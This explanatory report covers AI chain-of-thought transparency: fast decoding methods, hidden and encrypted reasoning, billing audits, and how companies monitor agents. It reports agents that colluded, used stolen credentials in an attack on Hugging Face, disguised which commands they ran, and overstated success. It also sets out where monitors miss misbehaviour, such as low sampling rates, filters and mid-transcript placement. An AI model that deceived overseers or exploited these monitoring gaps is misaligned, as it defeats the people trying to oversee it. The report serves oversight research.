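In an appendix, Leviathan and colleagues describe a variant called lenient speculative decoding. The software multiplies q by a number below 1 before comparing the two probabilities, so it accepts more drafted tokens. With a factor of 0.1, their translation model ran five times as fast, compared with 2.5 times under the exact rule. At that factor, no token can become more than ten times as likely as the large model would make it, but a token can become much less likely.

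In the "Wait" and "So" example, a factor of 0.5 is enough to make the software accept every draft, so the probability of "Wait" falls from 60% to the small model's 30%. An overseer looking for a rare admission of cheating could miss it if the small model seldom writes such admissions. This follows from the acceptance rule, though Leviathan and colleagues do not test it on reasoning models.

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, so there is less data to read. Xiaomi combined it with exact speculative decoding. Using half a byte per weight throughout the model made it worse at complex reasoning and coding, so Xiaomi did this only for the experts, which contain most of the weights, and trained the model to work with the lower precision. Its benchmark scores then stayed about the same. The wording of its reasoning may still change, so a developer who has tested how well monitors can read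 the original model's reasoning would have to test the compressed version too.

### Writing a block at a time

A diffusion language model starts with a block of random tokens and improves the whole block over several passes, much as an image generator turns visual noise into a picture. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, which anyone can download, by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B to work this way. It writes 256 tokens, or about 190 words, at a time:

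1. The software fills a block with random tokens.
2. The model predicts every token in the block at once. Each prediction can use the tokens on both sides, whereas an ordinary model can use only earlier ones.
3. The software keeps the tokens that the model is most certain about and replaces the others with new random ones.
4. The next pass gets this unfinished block, along with a vector for each position that blends the tokens the model found likely there.
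5. When the predictions settle, the software adds the finished block to the text and starts another.

A block takes about 12 passes on average, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. Each pass requires more arithmetic than usual, but DiffusionGemma still generates about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to its developers.

Inception sells diffusion models that can reason before answering. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* gives the company's figure of 1,009 tokens per second for Mercury 2. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception claims that the next version reaches 1,107 tokens per second on widely available Nvidia GPUs, with quality similar to that of GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort.

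In announcing *DiffusionGemma*, Google's O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) say that its output is worse than ordinary Gemma 4's and recommend the ordinary model when quality matters most. They warn that much of the speed advantage disappears in a busy data centre, where batching already keeps the chips occupied. Diffusion is therefore more attractive for someone running a model on their own computer than for a company serving millions of people.

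Writing many tokens at once doesn't have to change the final text. Xiaomi's drafter, a small model called DFlash, fills in a whole block of tokens in one pass. The large model then checks them by the usual rule, so any given reasoning text is as likely as it would be if the large model wrote alone.

### Can people read the drafts?

DiffusionGemma can make up to 48 passes before it finishes a block, and the finished text shows none of the revisions. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined how much this hides. They work at Google DeepMind, which made the model.

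They began with opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through a state that people can read. DiffusionGemma's upper limit is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if its drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The larger figure assumes all 48 passes and would be about a third as large in normal use.

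The vectors passed between drafts are the difficult part to check because they are lists of numbers instead of words. When the researchers reduced each vector to information about the eight most probable tokens, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. It did equally well when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%.

They then looked at these tokens in responses to 800 real user prompts. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, even in the earliest drafts. So most of the hidden material was guesses at the text the user would see. The lists of eight contained many more unrelated tokens, especially in late drafts, where the model often gave one token nearly all the probability and the other seven were mostly noise. The researchers could not rule out that some of the unrelated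 tokens carried hidden reasoning.

One example shows why the drafts can matter. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. It first put 9, worked out the reasoning further down the block, and then went back and changed the answer to 8 (which is right if 400 itself doesn't count). The finished text gives the answer first, although the model settled it after working out the reasoning.

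In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in the digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was necessary for the calculation but appeared only in the drafts.

Monitors that read only the finished responses did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with ordinary Gemma 4. This is good evidence for long responses, where the model finishes each block before starting the next and so has to put much of its reasoning into text. It is weaker evidence for reasoning that fits inside a single block, which Engels and colleagues did not test separately. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved in the one test that checks whether monitors can catch cheating, so the researchers could not compare the models on it.

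A monitor that read all the drafts would have to read 96 times as much text as the finished block, because each position has eight candidate tokens in each of 12 passes. Keeping only the more probable tokens would reduce this, but the monitor would still have much more to read.

### Writing less, or nothing

Gwern's suggestions for shrinking a model's reasoning all change the text, but the same list includes running chips at higher clock speeds, which would leave the text unchanged. Writing 900 tokens instead of 9,000 saves about as much decoding time as using a chip that is ten times as fast, but it gives an overseer only a tenth of the text.

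Latent reasoning can remove the text altogether, as in looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers more than once. Engels and colleagues were able to turn DiffusionGemma's vectors back into words partly because the model's design keeps them close to the vectors for ordinary tokens. They warn that future models may use vectors that are much harder to translate.

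## Who can see the reasoning, and why is it hidden?

The company that runs a model can read all the reasoning the model writes. What other people can see depends mostly on whether the company has published the model's weights.

| Reader | Closed model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | Open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and its monitors | everything the model writes | everything, on the developer's own servers |
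| A programmer who pays for access | a summary on request, and a token count | the full text |
| An ordinary user of an app | a summary at most | whatever the app displays |
| An outside evaluator | whatever the developer agrees to share | the full text |
| Someone running the model on their own hardware | nothing, because they can't get the weights | the full text |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the monitors' access. Inside the company, they check the full record of each task, including the chain of thought. For outside customers, OpenAI runs a similar system whenever the model uses a tool, and says this takes a significant amount of computing power. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says it now examines its agents' chains of thought much more closely than it did before that incident.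 (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.)

### What customers get back

OpenAI gives programmers only a summary of its closed models' reasoning, and some must verify their organisation's identity to get it. No display setting returns the raw chain of thought from Anthropic's Claude models either, according to *Thinking*, the company's guide for programmers who use them. Google provides summaries of its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models' reasoning on request.

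Two Chinese companies instead show the reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* both describe a separate field in each response that contains the model's reasoning as ordinary text.

| Company and models | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | never | on request | yes, if OpenAI doesn't store the conversation |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | never | on request | yes |
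| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | no | on request | yes, in some or all responses |
| DeepSeek V4 | yes | – | – |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | yes | – | – |

Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the default has been to return neither, so programmers have to request the summary.

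OpenAI also makes an exception for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* points out that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning. OpenAI could not practically withhold that reasoning, because anyone who runs the model generates the reasoning tokens on their own computer.

### Encrypted copies

A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task after pausing, for example to search the web. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its reasoning history in place, so an application must send the old reasoning back with each new request. Moonshot's customers receive this reasoning as readable text.

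OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can instead send customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer's software stores it and returns it unchanged with the next request, and the company decrypts it and gives the model the original text. The company does not use the readable summary for this. When Anthropic returns an empty summary field, a programmer can type something into it and send it back, but the model will never see it.

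A programmer can have a complete record of an agent's work on disk and still be unable to read the reasoning in it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs of Anthropic's coding agent to inspect its reasoning and finding a 600-character code with no text. McCanna says only customers with an enterprise agreement can get the full reasoning.

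The companies also limit where the encrypted copies work. OpenAI discards a copy if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 on, it also discards the copy if someone has edited the earlier conversation. Anthropic has similar checks, and several of its models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

### How a summary is made

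Anthropic uses a separate model to summarize the reasoning as it arrives, so users can read the summary piece by piece with little extra delay. Google also offers running summaries of its models' reasoning.

If a model is asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, a summary of its reasoning might be "I tested pairs that add up to 10 and found that 3 and 7 work." This is accurate but leaves out the failed guess of 5 and 5. A summary of 20,000 tokens of reasoning could leave out the step where the model went wrong, or a remark that it had found the answer key.

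Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but gives no figures for how often they miss something important. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide some evidence from a related task in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examines the Hugging Face incident. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise the records of other agents. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account of the episode didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive.

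The investigators found that Sol often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was analysing very long records, which is harder than summarising one answer, so we can't infer from this how often the companies' own summaries mislead. But it shows that a fluent summary can omit the fact an overseer most needs. For a user who sees only the summary, there is also a risk that the reasoning may misreport how the model got its answer, and the summary may then misreport the reasoning.

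### The reasons for hiding it

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought in 2024 for reasons of user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. It also did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought". Most companies that hide reasoning still give some version of these reasons.

The worry about competitors is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Reasoning is valuable for this because a model can learn from it how to reach an answer. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-weight model. The model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME after training on R1's written solutions, including the reasoning, and 47% after reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek told customers in an older guide that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning.

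OpenAI says its restrictions on encrypted reasoning are partly a safeguard against distillation. The restrictions inconvenience customers, who can lose a model's earlier reasoning by editing a conversation, so OpenAI evidently takes the threat seriously. The risk of distillation is a good reason to keep the reasoning from rival companies, and therefore from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

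Raw reasoning may also contain things that a company would never allow in an answer, such as dangerous instructions that a model works through before refusing a request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse.

But a company can hide the dangerous passages and show the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, returned all its reasoning except passages that Anthropic encrypted for safety. Any passage the filter misses goes straight to the user, and a single miss could do serious damage. DeepSeek and Moonshot accept this risk for all their customers.

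Another reason to hide the reasoning is to keep it useful for monitoring. If users could read the raw text, some would complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and the company would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. OpenAI found in 2025 that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Keeping the text private removes one motive for applying such pressure.

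Showing users the reasoning doesn't change the model; only training does. A company could publish the reasoning and promise not to train on people's reactions to it, but it would still be tempted to train the reasoning to suit readers. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 changed the reasoning for readers' benefit, though it may not have harmed monitoring.

Hiding the reasoning has also not been enough to keep it informative. OpenAI withheld the reasoning of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, yet Astra's is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. Raschka quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who calls chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" and says it is getting worse for reasons independent of architecture changes.

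Another reason to hide the reasoning is speed. When a programmer turns summaries off, Anthropic's servers can skip sending them and start sending the answer sooner. An application that never displays the reasoning loses nothing by turning them off.

### The case for showing more

Programmers want to see the reasoning because it helps them find mistakes. When a model gives an unexpected answer, Google recommends reading the summary of its reasoning to see how it broke down the task. Summaries from Anthropic's older models begin with a few lines of more detailed reasoning, which the company calls particularly helpful to people working on prompts. If those lines help, the complete text would presumably help more with a difficult problem.

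Customers are also responsible for what their agents do. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the wrong files. The log shows the command, and the summary may give a reason for it, but the company can't check whether the agent misread its instructions, followed a command planted in a file, or knowingly ignored a rule. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

Researchers need the raw reasoning text to test how well monitors work and whether the reasoning can be trusted. They can get it freely from open-weight models, but the results may not apply to a closed model that was trained differently. To study the closed model, they need permission from its developer, which has a stake in what they find.

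OpenAI admitted in 2024 that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. This helps a student who wants to learn how to solve a problem, but is little help to someone who suspects the model of cheating, because the model selects which ideas to repeat.

### Paying for text you can't read

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for the full reasoning, however much of it the customer sees. Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes 9,000 reasoning tokens, about what it uses at max effort, and then a 500-token answer. At $50 per million output tokens, the bill for the output is:

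| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 9,000 | $0.450 |
| Answer | 500 | $0.025 |
| Total | 9,500 | $0.475 |

About 95% of the money pays for text the customer can't read. In a longer conversation, the customer may pay for some of that text again. Recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and Anthropic charges for it as input each time the model processes it again. Google also charges for encrypted reasoning that a customer sends back.

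OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, but customers can't count the tokens themselves. If a company charged for 10,000 reasoning tokens when the model had written 9,000, the customer would pay five cents too much. For 100,000 such requests a month, the overcharge would total $5,000. This example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that any company overcharges.

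A customer can roughly check the token count by timing the response, but faster inference makes this check much less useful. At 45 tokens per second, an extra 1,000 tokens should add 22 seconds to the wait, which is easy to notice. At 750 tokens per second, they would add only 1.3 seconds, which a slow network could also cause.

Researchers have proposed audits that would verify the count without revealing the text. They rely on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data. A simple version of such an audit has three steps:

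1. The company attaches a secret random number to each reasoning token and hashes the two together. Without the random number, anyone could hash every token in the vocabulary and look for matches.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left. It sends that hash to the customer with the bill. The company can't change the list of tokens afterwards without changing the final hash.
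3. An auditor picks some positions in the list at random. For each one, the company reveals the token, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.

If the company has billed for 10,000 tokens and only 9,000 exist, each random pick has a 10% chance of being a missing token. With 30 picks, the auditor has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one. The audit would reveal at most 30 scattered tokens, from which a competitor could learn almost nothing.

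A dishonest company could fill the gaps with tokens that the model never wrote, so some proposals also test whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding reasoning and the answer. No audit of this kind can show whether the answer required 9,000 tokens or only 3,000, and a company that charges by the token earns more from the longer reasoning.

### What investigators learned from stored reasoning

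In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

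OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction.

The agents' reasoning helped explain behaviour that would otherwise have looked very strange. Faults in the test made many of their tasks impossible to complete as intended. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers and could have submitted them for full marks, but they spent days on much more elaborate schemes instead. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI had no such grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to learn how the grading worked, and seems to have had little to do with stealing answers.

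The chains of thought also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. An investigator who had only a list of actions might have concluded that the agents misunderstood their limits and needed clearer instructions.

The records of the agents' actions were less reliable than they looked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent succeed in erasing its past records, though they couldn't rule it out. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

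Access to more of the text changed the investigators' conclusions. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

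Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, the company allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They say that if OpenAI removed anything else important to their conclusions, they noted it in the published report. They also say they knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

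The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should have: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

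OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, and it already had the transcripts because the agents were running on its own systems. An incident at a customer's company could be harder to investigate. Some customers arrange for OpenAI not to retain their data, so the only surviving copy of the reasoning may be the encrypted one in the customer's files. Investigators could then read the reasoning only if the customer had kept the file and OpenAI agreed to decrypt it.

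## Can anyone keep up with thousands of tokens per answer?

People can't read as fast as a reasoning model writes. Other AI models can, so companies use monitoring models to read the reasoning and pass a few suspicious cases to people. How well this works depends largely on how many false alarms the monitors raise and how many bad cases they miss.

### Readers against writers

Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, so an average reader would need a little over 31 minutes to read it. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast can write it in about 13 seconds at its top speed of 750 tokens per second.

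| Writing speed (tokens per second) | Words per minute | Readers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,250 | 9 |
| 750 | 33,750 | about 140 |
| 3,431 | 154,000 | about 650 |

These readers would have to work without a break. If the 750-token model ran day and night and each reader worked 40 hours a week, keeping up would take about 600 readers. Mathematics and code would also take longer to read than ordinary non-fiction.

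A model running at an ordinary 50 tokens per second already writes more than nine people can read, so fast chips didn't create this problem. The number of agents matters at least as much as their speed. Reading everything a thousand agents write at that speed would take more than 9,000 people, though real agents spend some of their time waiting for tools.

Reading the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would have taken one person about 34 years of full-time work, even at one million tokens each.

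### From monitor to reviewer

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes how AI companies divide the work between models and people. In a typical version:

1. A monitoring model reads the transcript of each task, including the reasoning and the actions, and scores how suspicious it is.
2. Software flags the transcripts that score above some threshold.
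3. A filter removes common kinds of false alarm.
4. People read what is left and decide whether to dismiss it, investigate or undo what the agent did.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, and in one of every 1,000 the agent does something seriously wrong. The monitor flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the rest. The filter then keeps 80% of the bad transcripts it receives and 5% of the false alarms. A reviewer works eight hours a day and needs half an hour per transcript, about the time it takes to read 10,000 tokens.

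| | Bad | Innocent | Share that are bad | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 6,250 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% | 68 |
| Left after the filter | 72 | 50 | 59% | 8 |

The monitor in this example is quite accurate, yet eleven of every twelve transcripts it flags are innocent, because there are so many more innocent transcripts to begin with. In general,

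share of flags that are real = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of transcripts that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If only one transcript in 100,000 were bad, about one flag in 1,100 would be real. Without the filter, a reviewer reading 16 cases a day would find a real one about every 70 working days, and might well have stopped paying attention by then.

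The false-alarm rate has the largest effect on the number of reviewers needed. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that number from 68 to 12. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would catch nine more bad cases a day and hardly change the workload.

The filter makes the work manageable, but in this example it discards 18 real cases, on top of the ten the monitor missed. Those 28 are among almost 100,000 transcripts that nobody will read. If reviewers picked 100 of these at random, they would have only about a 3% chance of finding at least one real case. Random checks can show that a monitor misses a common problem, but they are unlikely to find a rare one.

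Long transcripts also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a transcript in pieces of 10,000 tokens and wrongly flags 1% of innocent pieces. An innocent transcript of a million tokens has 100 pieces, so if the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. To keep that chance at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of innocent pieces.

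Reasoning can also look suspicious when the final answer is legitimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes chains of thought in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried a hack and then removed it. The monitor flagged the reasoning as suspicious, although the final code was legitimate.

### How many alarms real monitors raise

OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and used a monitor to rate each result for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor rated 34 results 3 or higher, or about one in 1,600. These included using a password-like token, which the agent had taken from a running service, to read Slack messages. Another 13.6% were rated 1 or 2, often for overstating success. A company that had people review every result rated 1 or higher would have about 7,400 to check, compared with 34 if they reviewed only those rated 3 or higher.

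A rating of 4 means the monitor has classified the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says this rating has appeared only as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor. The formula predicts this result for very rare behaviour, but OpenAI would also see it if the monitor missed the real cases.

Google DeepMind used an experimental monitor to check one million finished coding tasks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) quotes the company's finding that most flags came from "agent misinterpretation or overeagerness to achieve a user's goal". These flags may be correct, since an overeager agent can still delete someone's files, but reviewers looking for a scheming model have to sort through them.

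Anthropic's staff have already fallen behind in a related job, checking the tasks used to train its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026, staff couldn't fix faulty tasks as fast as they found them. A person had to review each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false positives. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to rebuild the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use.

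In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare monitoring AI agents to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

### Why monitors can read so fast, and what it costs

A model writes one token at a time, but a monitor model can read thousands of tokens in one pass because the text already exists. Speculative decoding checks a few drafted tokens at once for the same reason. After reading, the monitor may need to write only one token, such as a score.

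If a monitor reads 10,000 tokens per second, it can check a 10,000-token chain of thought in about a second, whether the model took 13 seconds or 200 to write it. It can also start reading before the model has finished.

Reading in parallel saves time but little arithmetic. A monitor as large as the agent does roughly as much arithmetic for each token as the agent did. The total grows if the monitor rereads the whole transcript before every action. If an agent takes 30 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, the transcript is 60,000 tokens long, but the monitor reads 930,000 in total. The monitor can avoid most of this repetition by storing its intermediate results between steps.

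OpenAI runs its monitor on Astra "with significant compute cost". Srikumar and Nguyen give figures for a simpler kind of monitor, Anthropic's classifiers, which catch answers that break its rules. These originally added 23% to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. The saving might be smaller for a monitor that has to follow a long task, because a single step may look harmless without the steps before it. The second analysis also never runs on anything the light check misses.

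A company could also save money by checking only agents' actions, not their reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, reports that they disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

### Checking before or after an action

A monitor can check each action before it takes effect, or it can check afterwards while the agent carries on. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before each action, and the actions themselves take no time:

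| | Agent writing 75 tokens per second | Agent writing 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning time per action | 27 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Extra time from a 2-second check before each action | 7.5% | 75% |
| Further actions if an alert takes a minute | 2 | 22 |
| Further actions if a person takes ten minutes to respond | 22 | 225 |

Checking in advance is safer, but it loses much of the speed gain. With the two-second check, the agent that writes ten times as fast finishes the task only about six times as fast. Customers who pay extra for speed will notice, and the company may be tempted to skip checks or use a quicker, less careful monitor.

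Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but a faster agent can do ten times as much before anyone stops it. A human reviewer can't intervene between two actions 2.7 seconds apart, so software has to be able to stop the agent automatically.

If the agents do the same work in less time, an end-of-day review hardly changes, because the monitors have the same amount of text to read. But if customers use the speed to run ten times as many tasks, the example company needs about 76 reviewers after the filter instead of 8, and its monitoring bill rises tenfold.

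The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, argues that the need for immediate checks depends on what is at stake and whether the action can be undone. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a feature that works roughly this way. When an agent tries to run certain commands outside its restricted workspace, a second model checks whether they are safe and blocks those that are not. Most of the agent's work doesn't have to wait for this check.

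### Monitoring at the three companies

OpenAI monitors outside customers' Astra agents while they work, and the system can pause or end a conversation if it finds something potentially serious. OpenAI warns that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes". For some types of request, the system can't link the steps of a task together or stop the agent automatically. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, who then do some of the reviewing. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring also covers training and testing, and the system can page staff to stop a job.

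Anthropic has published more detail about its internal monitoring, most of which happens after the agent has acted. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives these rates for most of its employees' use:

| Traffic | Share checked | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | output only |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | output only |
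| Requests that take actions, from the most common agent software | 25% | prompt and output |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | prompt and output |
| All traffic | a further 0.02% | prompt and output |

The prompt-and-output monitor also checks everything that the output-only monitor flags. The two monitors flag about 1% of the traffic they check. A filter then removes 95% of the prompt-and-output monitor's flags. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, which would take two or three people even at two hours each.

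A low sampling rate is less of a problem for long tasks, because each request is another chance for a check. If 25% of requests are sampled, a task with ten requests has a 94% chance of being checked at least once, but at 0.2%, a task with 100 requests has only an 18% chance. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists nearly the same sampling rates for August. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

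Two sets of accidents show how cases can escape review. In the first, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the filter prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour. In the second, described in the August report, an agent started helper agents that no monitor covered, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The first case needed a different filter or more reviewers and the second needed wider coverage, so a better monitor would not have helped in either.

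Anthropic has also begun to check some actions before they run. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests, it built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape its test environments. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Google DeepMind (2026) measures its monitoring by the share of traffic it covers, the share of misbehaviour it catches and the time it takes to respond. According to The Decoder, its system already monitors the Gemini Spark agent live and can catch accidental data deletion as it happens. The company's safety team says in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it is still working to improve the quality, coverage and efficiency of its monitors.

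GovAI argues that the published figures don't let outsiders judge how well any of this works. It asks companies to report how many test attacks reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer takes seriously, and how long detection takes. Anthropic ran one small test of its filter, adding five transcripts of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic. Four got through to the end, but with only five cases, the true share that would get through could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

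### Finding one bad step in a long transcript

A monitor can read a long transcript quickly and still overlook the part that matters. Anthropic tested this by adding harmless text to transcripts that contained misbehaviour. One version of the monitor gave its verdict at once, and the other reasoned first. On a set of 20 hard cases, each run three times, they caught:

| Transcript | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
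|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 87% |
| 200,000 harmless tokens added before | 68% | 63% |
| 200,000 added before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

On a larger and apparently easier set, the monitor that reasoned first caught 87% of cases with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens added in front. The position of the misbehaviour seems to matter more than length alone. The monitor usually finds misbehaviour at the end but misses it in the middle.

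Anthropic points out that the last row is less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times during a transcript, so a new action is often near the end of what the monitor reads. But a company that ran a monitor only once, after a long task had finished, could get results like those in the last row. Running the monitor more often avoids this, but it takes more computing and creates more chances for a false alarm.

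*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had a pair of transcripts and a rule for judging them, average accuracy fell smoothly as the transcripts got longer. The average was misleading because two of the seven monitors were almost perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their results on short transcripts predicted this drop, so a company has to test its own monitor on transcripts as long as the ones its agents produce.

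METR found no convincing link between how long a task would take a person and how easy the task was to monitor. It thinks this is probably because its set of tasks was small and not very varied, so the result is only weak evidence that task length doesn't matter.

### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

Companies often use an older model as the monitor. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to watch the more capable Mythos Preview, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to test how well a monitor could follow Astra. A monitor doesn't need to be able to do the task itself, because a plain remark in the reasoning may be enough for it to recognise that an agent is cheating.

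In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task in 69 runs. Opus 4.6 caught 70% of these runs when it gave its verdict immediately and 93% when it reasoned first. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, similarly found that a weak monitor gets better at checking a strong agent when it can use more computing on each case. The benefit was greater when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought.

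Reasoning makes the monitor slower because it has to write its own tokens one at a time. A faster chip would speed up the monitor as well as the agent. In Anthropic's system, the monitor that reasoned first also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, compared with 0.3% for the one that didn't. Some of the extra flags may have been real problems, but people or a filter still had to handle more than three times as many.

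## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A monitor that reads every token of a chain of thought can still miss the reason for an answer, because the model may never have written it down. Tests since 2023 have found that chains of thought often omit factors that influenced the answer. Chains of thought are better at revealing what a model plans to do, particularly when the task is too hard to do without writing out the steps.

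### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. An unfaithful one can still be monitorable, depending on what the monitor is trying to find out.

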